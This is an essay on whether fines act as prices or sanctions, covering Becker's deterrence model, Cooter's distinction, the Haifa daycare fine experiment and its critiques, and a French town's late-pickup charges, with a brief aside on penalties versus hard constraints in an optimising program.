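# When fines work as prices: evidence from daycare centres, regulated companies and reinforcement learning

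## Prices, sanctions and constraints

A fine is money that an authority collects from someone who has broken a rule. It is usually meant to deter, which means making people break the rule less often because they expect a penalty. But a person or company that gains more from the breach than the fine costs may pay and carry on, and the fine then works like a price. Legal writers described this possibility in the nineteenth century, and economists expressed it in algebra in the 1960s. The same pattern has since appeared among parents who collect their children late, companies that profit from breaking regulations, and reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can.

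A speeding fine can be understood as a punishment or as a price. Suppose a driver does 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone and pays 50 dollars. Perhaps she has been punished for driving dangerously, or perhaps she has bought ten extra miles an hour at five dollars each and will buy them again the next time she is late for work. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), an early attempt to apply economics to law enforcement, describes a newspaper cartoon in which a police car carries a sign with the same rate. The sign sets a five-dollar fine for every mile over the limit and invites drivers to "pick out speed you can afford".

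*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) defines a price as a payment that entitles the payer to do something permitted, and a sanction as a detriment that an authority imposes on someone for doing something forbidden. The driver who bought her extra speed paid a price, and the driver who was punished suffered a sanction. Because a price entitles the payer to act, nobody has grounds to complain even if she pays it ten times. A sanction gives no such permission, so someone who repeats the act after being punished does wrong again. Whether this distinction affects what people do is a separate question, and Gary Becker's model is a good place to start because it leaves the distinction out.

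### Becker's inequality

Becker assumed that people decide about offences as they decide about everything else. Someone commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in elsewhere. On this view offenders need not have different motives from anyone else; their benefits and costs differ. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

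Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is what the offender gains from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is a utility function, which measures how much the offender values a given amount. The offender ends up with Y − f with probability p, and otherwise keeps all of Y.

The formula becomes much simpler for a risk-neutral person, someone who values a gamble at its average payoff. Write b for the gain from the breach over the best lawful alternative. A risk-neutral person offends when

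b > p × f

and the right-hand side, the probability of the penalty multiplied by its size, is the expected penalty.

If the probability of being fined is p = 0.1 and the fine is f = 50,000 dollars, the expected penalty is 5,000 dollars. People offend if they stand to gain more than that and otherwise comply. A company that stands to gain 8,000 dollars from each breach therefore offends, even though the fine is more than six times its gain. It keeps the full 8,000 nine times out of ten and loses a net 42,000 the tenth time, for an average profit of 3,000 per breach. At the same rate of detection, only a fine above 80,000 dollars would deter it. Judging whether a fine will deter offenders therefore requires knowing how often they pay it.

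For a risk-neutral offender, deterrence depends only on the probability of paying a fine, p, multiplied by its size, f. A fine of 10,000 with a one-in-two chance of paying it deters exactly as much as a fine of 500,000 with a one-in-a-hundred chance. But the second policy costs the public much less, since detection takes police, inspectors and courts, while writing a larger fine into a statute is nearly free. Becker (1974) therefore concludes in *Crime and Punishment* that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy lowers p towards zero and raises f to compensate. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of conviction. However, judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems out of proportion, and no authority can collect more than the offender owns.

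### Risk, shame and lost customers

Most people are risk-averse about large sums. Suppose a person has 100,000 dollars and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a common textbook assumption that makes each extra dollar matter less the more she has. Facing the same one-in-ten chance of a 50,000 dollar fine, she needs a gain of about 6,500 dollars to make the offence worthwhile, while a risk-neutral person needs only 5,000. The extra 1,500 compensates her for the risk of losing half her wealth. A company with 10 million dollars and the same utility function has a threshold of about 5,010. So the same fine, with the same chance of detection, deters a small party more than a large one, whose threshold is barely above the expected fine.

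Offenders' attitudes to risk determine whether raising the fine or catching more people deters more. Becker shows that a risk-averse offender responds more to a given percentage rise in the fine than to the same percentage rise in the probability of being caught. A risk-loving offender does the opposite, and a risk-neutral one responds equally to both. People with courtroom experience tend to say that certainty of detection deters more than severity, and Becker cites statistical estimates for seven American felonies that point the same way. In his framework, this implies that offenders, on balance, like risk. But they may instead give little thought to a severe punishment that seems remote, a possibility his formula leaves out.

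The formula can account for shame, though its critics sometimes understate this. Becker defined f as the monetary equivalent of the whole punishment, and he included "psychic" as well as monetary income in Y. Suppose a conviction would cost the company in the earlier example $30,000 in lost business on top of its $50,000 fine. The expected penalty would rise to 0.1 × $80,000 = $8,000, and the previously profitable breach would only break even.

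Offenders feel guilt whether or not they are caught, so guilt is not multiplied by p. Someone who would pay 2,000 dollars to avoid the feeling subtracts the full 2,000 from the gain and offends only if the gain exceeds 7,000. When the chance of detection is one in ten, this guilt deters as much as adding 20,000 dollars to the fine. Moral motives of ordinary strength can therefore outweigh large changes in the penalty, at least where detection is rare.

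This arithmetic assumes that shame and guilt stay the same when the authority changes the fine. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) includes the same condition in what it calls the deterrence hypothesis, which holds that a penalty will reduce a behaviour if everything else is unchanged. The paper also reports that parents at Israeli daycare centres came late more often after a fine came in. Becker's inequality allows for this result, because if the fine goes up by 10 and the guilt goes down by 20, the total deterrent falls by 10.

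### The jump at the legal standard

Becker used the word "price" for every kind of punishment. According to the summary of Cooter's article in the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, a 1985 column of reviews, Cooter thought that economists see law as a set of official prices and so overlook that some misbehaviour should not be for sale. He also thought that legal scholars, who see law as a set of commands backed by threats, overlook that officials cannot run an economy efficiently by giving orders.

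His main point is about how a person's costs rise as they do more of something. If a river authority charges factories 40 dollars for each tonne of waste they discharge, a factory keeps discharging until the next tonne would save it less than 40 dollars. If the authority raises the charge to 60 dollars, the factory also stops discharging the tonnes that save it between 40 and 60 dollars. The cost never jumps, because a little more waste always adds only a little to the charge.

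Now suppose the authority lets each factory discharge 100 tonnes without charge, forbids any more, and fines every factory that exceeds the limit 50,000 dollars. A factory that would save 60 dollars by discharging one more tonne will stay within the limit. Cutting the fine to 40,000 dollars or raising it to 60,000 wouldn't change that decision, because the factory would be indifferent only if the fine were 60 dollars. But lowering the limit from 100 tonnes to 90 would reduce the factory's discharge by ten tonnes.

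Cooter predicts that priced behaviour responds to the amount charged and how often the authority collects it, while sanctioned behaviour responds mainly to the standard, the line between permitted and forbidden, and much less to moderate changes in the size or frequency of the penalty. *Prices and Sanctions?*, a Living Economics teaching note on Cooter's article, adds that most people will obey a reasonable legal standard anyway, and that the jump in cost at the line reinforces this habit.

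Much of this depends on the sanction being more than large enough to deter most of the people who face it. Suppose the river authority detects only one violation in ten. The expected penalty falls to 5,000 dollars, and at 60 dollars a tonne the factory covers it by discharging 84 tonnes over the limit. The fine is also flat, meaning that its size is the same whatever the length, harm or frequency of the breach. This makes it a bad price, because once the factory has exceeded the limit, every further tonne is free. A flat fine that is too small still prevents trivial breaches, since discharging an extra tonne or two is not worth the expected penalty, but it gives anyone who does exceed the limit a reason to go well past it.

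Cooter also advised officials to choose between sanctions and prices according to what they can find out. If they know roughly how people should behave but cannot measure the harm in each case, they should set a standard and back it with a sanction. Drunk driving fits this description, since nobody can measure how much danger one particular trip involved, but it is fairly clear that people should not drive drunk. When officials can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is best, they should set a price and let people decide how much to do. Measured factory waste is closer to this case, because a ministry may have a decent estimate of the damage per tonne but not know which factories can cut back cheaply.

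A payment's official name does not settle whether it is a price or a sanction, so Cooter proposed a test. A price does not depend on the payer's state of mind and usually varies with the harm. A sanction is usually heavier for someone who acted deliberately or with malice, and it need not vary with the harm. In the law on compensation for accidents, he classed strict liability as a price, because a person pays for the damage however careful he was, and negligence liability as a sanction, because a person pays only if he fell below a standard of care. By this test, the tariff on the cartoon police car is close to a price, because it rises by the mile and does not depend on why the driver was in a hurry.

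In 1897, long before economists came to see legal sanctions as prices, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know only the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the material consequences he can predict. For the bad man, law is a list of charges. In *Guidance Rules and Enforcement Rules*, Nance (1997) blames the bad man, rather than economics as such, for the distorted picture of law he finds in conventional law and economics. He would use the bad man only in settings where somebody has shown that he is relevant. That seems right, and it makes the question partly empirical, because some people and organisations do read the law as a price list, and finding out which ones do, and when, takes evidence.

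### Fines set equal to harm

When a company pays a fine and continues the conduct, economists do not always conclude that the fine has failed, though most people would.

When the expected penalty for a breach equals the harm it does, companies commit only the breaches that gain them more than others lose. In the earlier example, a fine of 50,000 dollars with a one-in-ten chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 5,000 dollars. If each breach also does 5,000 dollars' worth of harm to other people, the penalty matches the harm. Three companies consider the breach, with gains of 2,000, 4,000 and 12,000 dollars. The first two comply, which is the better outcome because they would have gained less than the harm they caused. The third offends and gains 12,000 dollars while the rest of society loses 5,000, leaving everyone together 7,000 dollars better off than if it had complied. A fine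 heavy enough to stop the third company would have prevented that net gain.

Becker derived this as a condition on the optimal fine. If catching offenders cost nothing, the authority could catch them all, and the fine should equal the harm from one more offence. If catching them costs something, the fine should cover that cost too. He preferred fines to prison wherever they are feasible, because a fine moves money from one person to another, while prison uses up guards, buildings and the prisoner's own time. An optimal fine fully compensates the "victims", by which he meant everyone in society other than the offender.

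The best number of offences is therefore usually above zero. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, an encyclopedia entry on Becker's essay, describes it as the amount of crime that minimises society's total loss, counting both the harm crime does and the cost of fighting it. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, and admitted that the question sounded strange when put that way.

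A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to others. Masur and Posner, in *Toward a Pigouvian State*, report that most economists want governments to use such taxes against pollution and similar harms. American regulators typically have the legal authority to do so, but they rarely use it and issue commands instead. Masur and Posner think this is a massive failure of efficiency. Cooter's rule suggests a partial defence of the agencies when they know what good conduct looks like but cannot put a figure on the damage.

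The economists' argument depends on an accurate estimate of the harm. Suppose the breach actually causes 20,000 dollars of harm and the expected penalty is still 5,000. The company that gains 8,000 from the breach will still commit it, and society as a whole will be 12,000 worse off. To an outsider, this looks the same as the harmless case, because in both a company broke a rule, paid the fine and made a profit. Judging whether the fine failed in the economists' sense requires knowing both the expected penalty and the harm, and public debate about fines often includes neither.

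### Acts that are not for sale

A more basic objection is that some acts are forbidden because no payment makes them acceptable. Becker considered a version of this objection, the complaint that fines are immoral because they let people buy offences as they buy bread. He replied that every punishment is a price in this sense. The price of stealing a car might be six months in jail, which differs from a fine only in being measured in time instead of money.

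This argument works against people who dislike fines but accept prison, but not against someone who holds that neither punishment gives a thief the right to steal the car. A thief who has served six months does not have permission to take another one. A judge will normally treat a second theft as worse than the first, whereas a shop does not object to a customer's second purchase.

I think the two camps disagree mainly about whether the offender's gain should count. Becker measures the damage from offences as the harm to others minus the gain to offenders. This is sensible for a delivery van that stops in a bus lane, since the delivery is worth something. But it is hard to accept that an attacker's enjoyment should reduce the damage from an assault at all. If the gain counts for nothing, every offence is a pure loss, and the only reason to tolerate any of them is that prevention costs money.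 Becker's framework can handle this, since he says punishments should be high enough to eliminate an offence when its harm always exceeds the gain and enforcement is free. But the framework does not determine whose gains to include, which is a moral judgment people have to make before they calculate anything.

Whether a fine is a price or a sanction also affects how much a rich offender should pay. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whom Becker quotes, thought fixed fines were extremely unequal and wanted them to be proportional to the offender's fortune. Becker disagreed, because if the aim is to minimise social loss, the fine should depend on the harm, and a speeding millionaire does no more harm than a speeding cleaner. If the fine is a price, Becker is right, just as bread costs both of them the same. If it is a sanction, both have the same duty to slow down, but a flat fine gives the millionaire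 much less reason to do so.

### Penalties and hard constraints

Computing has a similar contrast. An optimiser is any procedure that searches a set of options for the one with the highest score. Suppose an optimiser plans routes for a delivery robot. The road scores 60 points and a shortcut across a flower bed scores 100. The designer wants to protect the flowers and can do so in two ways.

One way to discourage the shortcut is to subtract a penalty from its score of 100. With a penalty of 30 points, the shortcut still scores 70 and the robot drives over the flowers. With a penalty of 50, it scores 50 and the robot keeps to the road. But if an urgent parcel later raises the shortcut's score to 200 before the penalty, it scores 150 after the penalty and the robot drives over the flowers again. The penalty leaves the shortcut available and only raises the score it needs before the robot will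 take it.

The other is a hard constraint, a rule that removes an option regardless of what it would gain. The designer deletes the flower bed from the map, so the program compares only the remaining routes, however urgent the parcel is or however many points it is worth.

Becker's inequality fits such a program better than it fits most people. The program feels no guilt and has no customers to lose, so only b and p × f matter unless the designer has written similar losses into the score. Cooter's jump also needs care here, because a penalty larger than any gain the program could find has the same effect as a hard constraint, but the designer has to know in advance how large the gains can get.

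Hard constraints also have drawbacks. The designer has to specify the forbidden option correctly, and a robot that cannot cross the flower bed may still cross the vegetable patch. A constraint also applies without exception. A device that limits a car to 30 miles an hour prevents speeding in a way that no fine can, but it also slows down a driver taking an injured passenger to hospital.

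## The Haifa daycare experiment

Between January and June 1998, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran an experiment in ten private daycare centres in one part of Haifa, Israel. Each centre took about 35 children aged one to four and charged 1,400 new Israeli shekels (about 380 dollars) a month per child. The contract parents signed at the start of the year gave the opening hours as 7:30 to 16:00 but had no terms on late pickup. When a parent came late, a teacher stayed with the child. Teachers took turns doing this and knew when they were hired that it was part of the job. Few parents came after 16:30.

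The experiment lasted 20 weeks. For the first four, Gneezy and Rustichini only counted late pickups. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of NIS 10 for each child still there after 16:10, posting the notice on the board where parents looked for announcements every day. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill, and the money went to the owner, not to the teacher who had stayed late. The other four centres had no fine and served as controls. At the start of week 17, the six centres posted another notice cancelling the fine without giving a reason, and the researchers kept counting late pickups for four more weeks.

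The NIS 10 fine was small compared with other Israeli fines of the time, such as NIS 75 for illegal parking or NIS 1,000 for driving through a red light. It was less cheap compared with a babysitter, who earned NIS 15 to 20 an hour. At that rate, NIS 10 would have paid for 30 to 40 minutes, and few parents were that late. A parent who was late on all 20 working days of a month would have owed NIS 200, a seventh of the monthly fee. The fine was flat, so a parent who was 40 minutes late paid the same as one who was 15 minutes late.

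Late parents were almost certain to be detected, because a teacher had to hand over the child, so p in Becker's inequality was about 1 and the expected penalty was about NIS 10. If nothing else changed, parents who valued being late at less than NIS 10 should have started coming on time.

### Late pickups doubled

The fined centres averaged 8.0 late pickups a week before the fine, 16.4 while it was in force, and 18.7 after it was removed. The control centres averaged 10.0, 9.2 and 8.3 over the same periods. The table gives the weekly average for each centre, with the change from the first period to the second in the last column.

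| Centre | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 | Change, first to second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fined) | 7.25 | 12.5 | 15.25 | +5.25 |
| 2 (fined) | 5.25 | 12.2 | 13.25 | +6.95 |
| 3 (fined) | 8.5 | 16.8 | 22 | +8.30 |
| 4 (fined) | 9 | 19.1 | 20.25 | +10.10 |
| 5 (fined) | 11.75 | 24.6 | 29.5 | +12.85 |
| 6 (fined) | 6.25 | 13.1 | 12 | +6.85 |
| 7 (control) | 8.75 | 7.2 | 6.75 | −1.55 |
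| 8 (control) | 13.25 | 10.9 | 9.25 | −2.35 |
| 9 (control) | 4.75 | 5.5 | 4.75 | +0.75 |
| 10 (control) | 13.25 | 13.1 | 12.25 | −0.15 |

Most pickups were on time throughout. Based on about 34 children per fined centre and a five-day week, late pickups rose from roughly 5% of all pickups to roughly 10%.

The increase took about a month to build up. In the first week of the fine, the six centres averaged 6.5 late pickups, slightly fewer than before. The control centres also had unusually few that week, so the drop may not have been a deterrent effect. The fined centres then averaged 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 in the next three weeks. Individual centres were much more erratic than these averages. Centre 4, for example, had 6, 24, 8 and 22 late pickups in the same four weeks.

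This slow start also explains most of the apparent rise after the fine ended. The average of 16.4 for the fine period includes the early weeks, when lateness was still climbing. The centres averaged 19.5 in the last four weeks of the fine and 18.7 in the four weeks after it. Gneezy and Rustichini found no statistically significant difference between these two periods, so removing the fine had no clear effect.

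### How likely is this by chance?

Gneezy and Rustichini used an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between periods with the ordinary scatter from week to week. They found no significant difference between the two groups before the fine, and no trend in the controls over the 20 weeks. In the fined centres, the first four weeks differed from every later four-week block, and the p-value was never above 0.0002. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were at work.)

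These tests use 120 weekly counts from the fined centres, but the counts come from only six centres and include the same parents week after week. A cruder check, which the paper does not include, uses each centre only once. Late pickups rose by at least 5.25 a week in every fined centre and by at most 0.75 in any control. If the fine had no effect, each centre's change would have been the same whichever group it was in. There are 210 ways to choose four controls from ten centres, and only one puts the four smallest changes in the control group, so the chance of that happening is 1 in 210, or about 0.5%.

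That makes luck in the draw an unlikely explanation, provided the draw was random. But the calculation assumes the counts are accurate, and the fine may have affected their accuracy. Before the fine, a teacher who forgot to record a late parent cost nobody anything. Afterwards, the owner lost NIS 10 each time, so staff may have kept better lists, which would show more lateness even if parents behaved exactly as before. The timing counts against this explanation, because better record-keeping should have raised the numbers in the first week of the fine and perhaps let them fall again after week 16, and neither happened.

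The fine applied from 16:10, but Gneezy and Rustichini do not say whether the centres counted a parent who arrived at 16:05 as late. If the centres did, part of the increase could have come from parents who took the notice as permission to arrive up to ten minutes after closing. Those parents would not have been buying extra childcare at NIS 10 a time, because they would not have paid the fine.

### The missing centres

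The experiment began with twelve centres. Gneezy and Rustichini explain in a footnote that they left out two because the records were incomplete.

In a preliminary draft dated 5 October 1998, Gneezy and Rustichini left out only one centre for this reason and reported results for eleven, seven of them fined. The published paper omits one of those seven, a centre with 35 children that averaged 6.25 late pickups a week before the fine, 6.3 during it and 5.0 afterwards. Readers of the published paper cannot tell that this was the only fined centre where lateness had not gone up.

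There may be an innocent reason. The draft's regressions use 140 weekly counts from fined centres (seven centres times 20 weeks), so the authors had a number for every week at that point. They may have later found some of those numbers unreliable. The draft was plainly unfinished, with rows of Xs in place of some dates and figures.

Putting the centre back weakens the result slightly. The average for the fined centres becomes 7.75 before the fine, 15.0 during it and 16.75 after it, so lateness still nearly doubles while the fine is in force. One control now shows a larger rise than one fined centre. There are 330 ways to choose four controls from eleven centres, and two of them give a result at least this lopsided, so the probability of such a result if the fine had no effect is 1 in 165.

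### What the authors claimed

Gneezy and Rustichini wrote that a "large enough" fee would eventually reduce lateness, and they did not conclude that fines generally backfire. They thought it easy to imagine a fine so large that no parent would come late. They noted that many American daycare centres announce a large late fee at the start of the year, which rises with the length of the delay. From casual observation, it seemed to them that few American parents came late, but they had not measured this and suggested that somebody should.

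In the published abstract, they wrote that the result contradicts the prediction of the deterrence hypothesis, but in the draft they had written that it was not immediately evidence against the hypothesis. The draft's wording seems more accurate, because the hypothesis predicts what a fine does when everything else stays the same, and they believed this fine had also changed how parents understood an incomplete contract (an agreement that leaves unstated what follows from some breaches). They offered two accounts of that change and said they could not tell from their data which was right.

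Gneezy and Rustichini saw no reason to think the effect was limited to minor faults such as a late pickup. They suggested that a government's announcement of tougher action against tax evasion might also have a different effect from the one intended. The experiment provides no evidence on this. Late pickup was a mild offence with a small fine, and parents who came late were certain to be caught. Tax evasion usually differs in all three respects.

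### Rubinstein's objections

More than 2,000 works have cited the paper, according to Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*. In *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005), the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein used the paper as an example of a result that behavioural economists had accepted too easily because it was intuitive and "sexy". A post on the economics website Econlib reproduces the main passages.

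Rubinstein doubted that anyone could have carried out the experiment as the paper described it. He wrote that he knew Israel well and that people there rarely enforce rules. So he asked how the researchers had collected their data. He reported that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records for accuracy, and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers, which he found odd.

He blamed the authors, whom he called overly motivated, and a refereeing process that puts too much trust in authors' data. He also blamed himself, because he had known about the faulty procedure and had not bothered to write a comment on it. But he mainly blamed the economists who had publicised the paper without examining it. One of the descriptions he quoted, by the behavioural economist Colin Camerer, said that parents paid for each minute they were late, when they actually paid a flat NIS 10.

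Rubinstein's complaint about the records is serious. The result depends entirely on a few hundred weekly tallies, and the paper does not describe any independent check on them. But he did not show that any of the tallies were wrong. Careless counting would normally add noise to both groups, and noise alone would be unlikely to separate the six fined centres so cleanly from the four controls. To create the result, the errors would have had to coincide with the fine, for example if staff started keeping better lists when it was introduced.

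His point about enforcement raises a different possibility. If some centres announced the fine but never collected it, parents there were responding only to the announcement. Lateness would still have gone up, but it would be odd to say those parents had paid for it.

### The second study

In a short note, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (September 2005), Gneezy and Rustichini reported that they had repeated the experiment with some changes that Rubinstein had suggested. The most notable change was that the managers agreed to let Rubinstein telephone them and ask about the experiment.

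The design was otherwise close to the first. There were again ten centres, six with a fine of NIS 10 and four without, this time over 18 weeks. All the centres belonged to a private organisation that advised its managers either to have no fine or to charge NIS 10, so NIS 10 was a fine real managers used. One of the two economists interviewed some parents at random, who told him that the centre collected the fine at the end of the month. This reduces the doubt about enforcement, though the evidence is only a handful of interviews and covers only the new centres.

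Late pickups again rose in the six fined centres and stayed constant in the controls. The difference between the periods before and during the fine was significant (p < 0.00001), though Gneezy and Rustichini warned that such standard tests are not entirely correct for these data.

They drew attention to two new findings. One was that lateness rose further after the fine ended, and this time the increase was statistically significant (p = 0.0045). If parents had treated the fine as a price, they might well come late more often once lateness was free. But the test compares the weeks after the fine with the whole period of the fine. In the first experiment, that comparison also suggested a rise, which disappears when only the last weeks of the fine are used. If lateness built up as slowly in the second study, the rise there could disappear in the same way, and the note has no test that would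 settle this.

The other finding came from recording each family separately, whereas the first study had only weekly totals for each centre. Families who were often late at the beginning tended to be late throughout, with or without a fine. In the fined centres, these families also increased their lateness the most. Chance would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a family that was often late in the first month through bad luck would normally be late less often afterwards. So the fine seems to have had its largest effect on parents who already found it hard, or not very important, to arrive by 16:00.

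The note is inconsistent about when the fine began. In one place the fine starts at the beginning of week 4, and in another it starts in week 5, after four weeks without a fine. The 1998 draft of the first paper contains the same inconsistency, so it may just be careless wording. If the fine did start in week 4, the comparison counts one week with the fine as a week without it, which would probably make the measured increase a little too small, assuming lateness began to rise straight away.

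The second study does not fully answer Rubinstein. The same two researchers ran it, and the note gives its weekly results only as graphs. It does not describe how anyone checked the records or report whether Rubinstein ever made his calls. He had been refused access to the teachers in the first study, and the new arrangement covered only the managers. In the first study's centres, managers went home at 13:00, three hours before any parent could be late.

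Gneezy and Rustichini ended the note by saying that a more detailed analysis was in preparation, but more than twenty years later none is easy to find.

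## Why a fine might increase lateness, and what later tests found

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations for the extra lateness in Haifa. In the first, parents consider only their own interests, and the fine leads them to believe that the owner will punish lateness less severely than they had feared. In the second, parents had avoided being late out of consideration for the teacher, and after the fine was introduced they no longer felt they had to.

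### What parents learn from a fine

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents filled the gap in the Haifa contract by assuming roughly that the centre would look after a late child free of charge, but that lateness should be exceptional and the owner might act if a parent came late too often. Parents therefore came late now and then, but not often enough to find out what the owner would do.

The fine made each late pickup cost NIS 10 more, but it also gave parents reason to think that NIS 10 was the worst that could happen. Suppose being late is worth NIS 25 to a father. He thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that one more late pickup will lose his child the place at the centre, which he would pay NIS 2,000 to avoid. His expected penalty is NIS 40, so he comes on time. Once the fine is announced, he expects to lose only NIS 10, so he comes late and is NIS 15 better off. If the owner then cancels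 the fine and the father still expects no other penalty, he is NIS 25 better off each time he is late. On this account, Becker's inequality holds, and the fine raised lateness because it cut the expected penalty from NIS 40 to NIS 10.

Gneezy and Rustichini also sketch a formal game. Severe and mild owners are equally common, and parents do not know which type they face. A severe owner can expel a child, while a mild owner can only charge a fine. Either can also do nothing, which avoids the fixed cost of introducing a penalty. In each period the owner moves first, and then all the parents choose how late to be. A parent gains v from each unit of delay. If there is a fine, he pays f per unit, so his payoff is (v − f) × delay, where v is larger than f.

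This game has an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone) that resembles what happened in Haifa. Parents settle on a modest delay, d*, the longest an owner will tolerate before acting becomes worthwhile. They don't exceed d* because the owner might be severe and expel the child, and they would lose far more from expulsion than they could gain from the extra delay. But when an owner charges a fine, parents learn that she is mild. Every unit of delay then brings them v − f, which is positive, so they choose the maximum. They continue to do so if she later drops the fine, because she is still mild.

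In this equilibrium, lateness starts low, rises after the fine is introduced and does not fall when the fine is removed. The equilibrium might also explain why the centres had no fine before the study, since a mild owner who fines parents reveals that she has no harsher penalty.

In the game, only mild owners can charge fines, so a fine proves that the owner is mild. Much depends on this assumption, because a real owner could fine parents first and later expel those who kept coming late. If the father in the example had still seen a 1 in 100 chance of expulsion after the notice, his expected penalty would have been 10 + 20 = 30, and he would have kept coming on time. So the fine increases lateness only if parents believe it is the maximum penalty. The Haifa notice may have encouraged this belief, because it mentioned no other consequence and stated that the "Authority for Private Day-Care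 Centers in Israel" had approved the decision.

The game also predicts that parents will jump to the maximum delay at once, but lateness in Haifa took about a month to build up. This gradual rise fits better with Gneezy and Rustichini's informal version, in which parents come late a little more often, see that nothing happens beyond the fine, and then come late more often still.

They add a variant in which parents affect one another. If a teacher is already waiting with one child, a second late parent causes her almost no extra trouble. A centre can therefore settle into a pattern where nearly everyone is punctual, because a lone latecomer would be a nuisance, or one where many parents are late, because somebody always is. The fine may have moved centres from the first pattern to the second, and cancelling it would not move them back. This is plausible in Haifa, where late pickups at the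 fined centres rose from between one and two a day to more than three, so a late parent would rarely have been the only one.

### From favour to service

The second explanation rests on social norms. Before the fine, parents may have thought that the contract ended at four and that a teacher who stayed later was being generous, so they should not take advantage of her patience. After the fine, they may have seen late care as a paid service, like care earlier in the day, and thought they could buy as much of it as they liked.

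Economists use the term crowding out when a payment or fine weakens a moral or social motive for the same act, and crowding in when it strengthens one. *La construction d’une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) traces the idea to work on blood donation in the early 1970s, which found that moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students offered and that larger payments raised it again. It also cites a study in which Swiss citizens became less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes when offered money. *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024) describes a 2008 test of paying for blood with mixed results, in which payment reduced donations among women.

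Gneezy and Rustichini needed three norms to explain the Haifa data. The first is that people should accept free help with restraint, but may buy as much of a service as they find convenient. This doesn't quite apply to the daycare centres, because the notice used the word "fine" and a flat charge that starts after ten free minutes is an odd price. They therefore added a second norm, "A fine is a price".

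These two norms explain the rise in lateness, but not why it stayed high in the last four weeks, after the fine was removed. Late care was free again, so under the first norm, parents should have shown restraint. Gneezy and Rustichini considered whether four weeks was too short for parents to readjust, but thought it wasn't, since parents had taken only two or three weeks to double their lateness. They proposed a third norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". Under this norm, late care was still a commodity after its price dropped to zero, and people take a lot of a free commodity.

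They admitted that using three norms to explain three facts "may not look optimal". The third norm is the weakest because it nearly restates the observation it is meant to explain. The information account needs no such norm, because cancelling the fine would not lead parents to think that an owner who had already shown she was lenient had become strict.

Parents may also have kept arriving late after the fine was removed because of how managers explained the change. The managers had instructions to tell any parent who asked that the fine had been a trial and that the results were being evaluated. A parent who heard this had little reason to think that the centre was once again looking after late children as a favour.

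### A small payment for correct answers

Gneezy and Rustichini cited another of their experiments, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, as independent support. Every participant received NIS 60 for taking part and then tried to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. One group got no further payment, while the other three got NIS 0.10, NIS 1 or NIS 3 for each correct answer. The NIS 0.10 group did worse than every other group, including the one with no payment per answer.

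Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that no price is different from a very low one. The participants had been answering because they felt they owed it to the experimenters, and mentioning money turned the task into poorly paid work. Deschamps and Pénin describe a related field experiment, with children who collected donations for charity, and draw the same practical lesson that a small payment can remove more motivation than it adds, and only a substantial one increases effort.

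This supports the idea that a small sum can change how people see a task. It doesn't test the third norm, because in the design they describe nobody withdrew the payment afterwards. What people infer from the payment could also explain the result, since a researcher who offers NIS 0.10 for a correct answer does not seem to care much whether the answer is correct.

### Telling the accounts apart

The father in the earlier example came on time because being late carried an expected loss of NIS 40. If he had instead come on time out of guilt that mattered to him as much as that loss, and the notice had relieved the guilt, he would have behaved the same way. Researchers therefore cannot use weekly counts of late parents to distinguish between the two explanations.

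Other observations could help distinguish the information account from the norm account. A centre might introduce the same NIS 10 fine while announcing that it will still expel the children of persistent latecomers. The fine would then give parents no reassurance, so on the information account lateness should not rise. On the norm account, parents would still see late care as something they can buy, so they should be late more often until they start to worry about expulsion. A second test could use a centre whose contract already rules out anything worse than a reminder. Parents there would learn nothing from a fine about harsher penalties, so it should deter purely selfish parents who value lateness at less than NIS 10. If lateness rose anyway, norms would be the better explanation.

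Another test is to vary how the fine is described. A parent who only wants to know what the owner can do to him should not care whether the NIS 10 is called a contribution to costs or a punishment for being inconsiderate, but one who is wondering whether he is doing something wrong may care a lot. Researchers can also ask parents, before and after a fine, how likely they think expulsion is and how bad they feel about arriving late.

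Parents may also have come late more often because they learned that others did. They read in the Haifa notice that "some parents have been coming late", which would have been news to anyone who had assumed that everyone else was punctual. Deschamps and Pénin argue that parents keep to the closing time partly because they believe other parents do. They cite experiments by Mulder and colleagues in which sanctions reduced cooperation between players who initially trusted each other. If learning about other parents' lateness explains the increase in Haifa, the same notice without the fine should also have increased lateness.

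### Asnières-sur-Seine

Asnières-sur-Seine, a town of about 83,000 people near Paris, runs 32 leisure centres where children can stay after school until 18:30. On 1 January 2013 it began charging parents who came late. Lateness was already rare there: Deschamps and Pénin put it at 159 late pickups a month in 2012, or 0.6% of all pickups, compared with about 5% in Haifa before the fine there. The resulting overtime cost the town about 9,000 euros a year out of a budget of 127 million. The mayor was more concerned about the staff. He told the council about a parent whom people had seen shopping at the supermarket before he arrived an hour late and didn't apologise.

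A working group of parents, centre staff, councillors and officials spent a year on the scheme. The first version charged a flat 10 euros per half-hour and allowed for exclusion from the third late pickup. The version the council adopted, by 34 votes to 3 with 7 abstentions, charged for every quarter-hour begun, at a rate based on the family's income and size. The poorest families paid 1 euro per quarter-hour and the richest 10. Two parents working full-time on the minimum wage paid 3 euros per quarter-hour, or 12 euros for an hour, when the minimum wage was 9.43 euros an hour before deductions. A first delay of up to 15 minutes was free, but after a second late pickup the family had to pay for both. The town also warned that it could exclude families who kept coming late after several penalties, but did not say how many penalties that meant.

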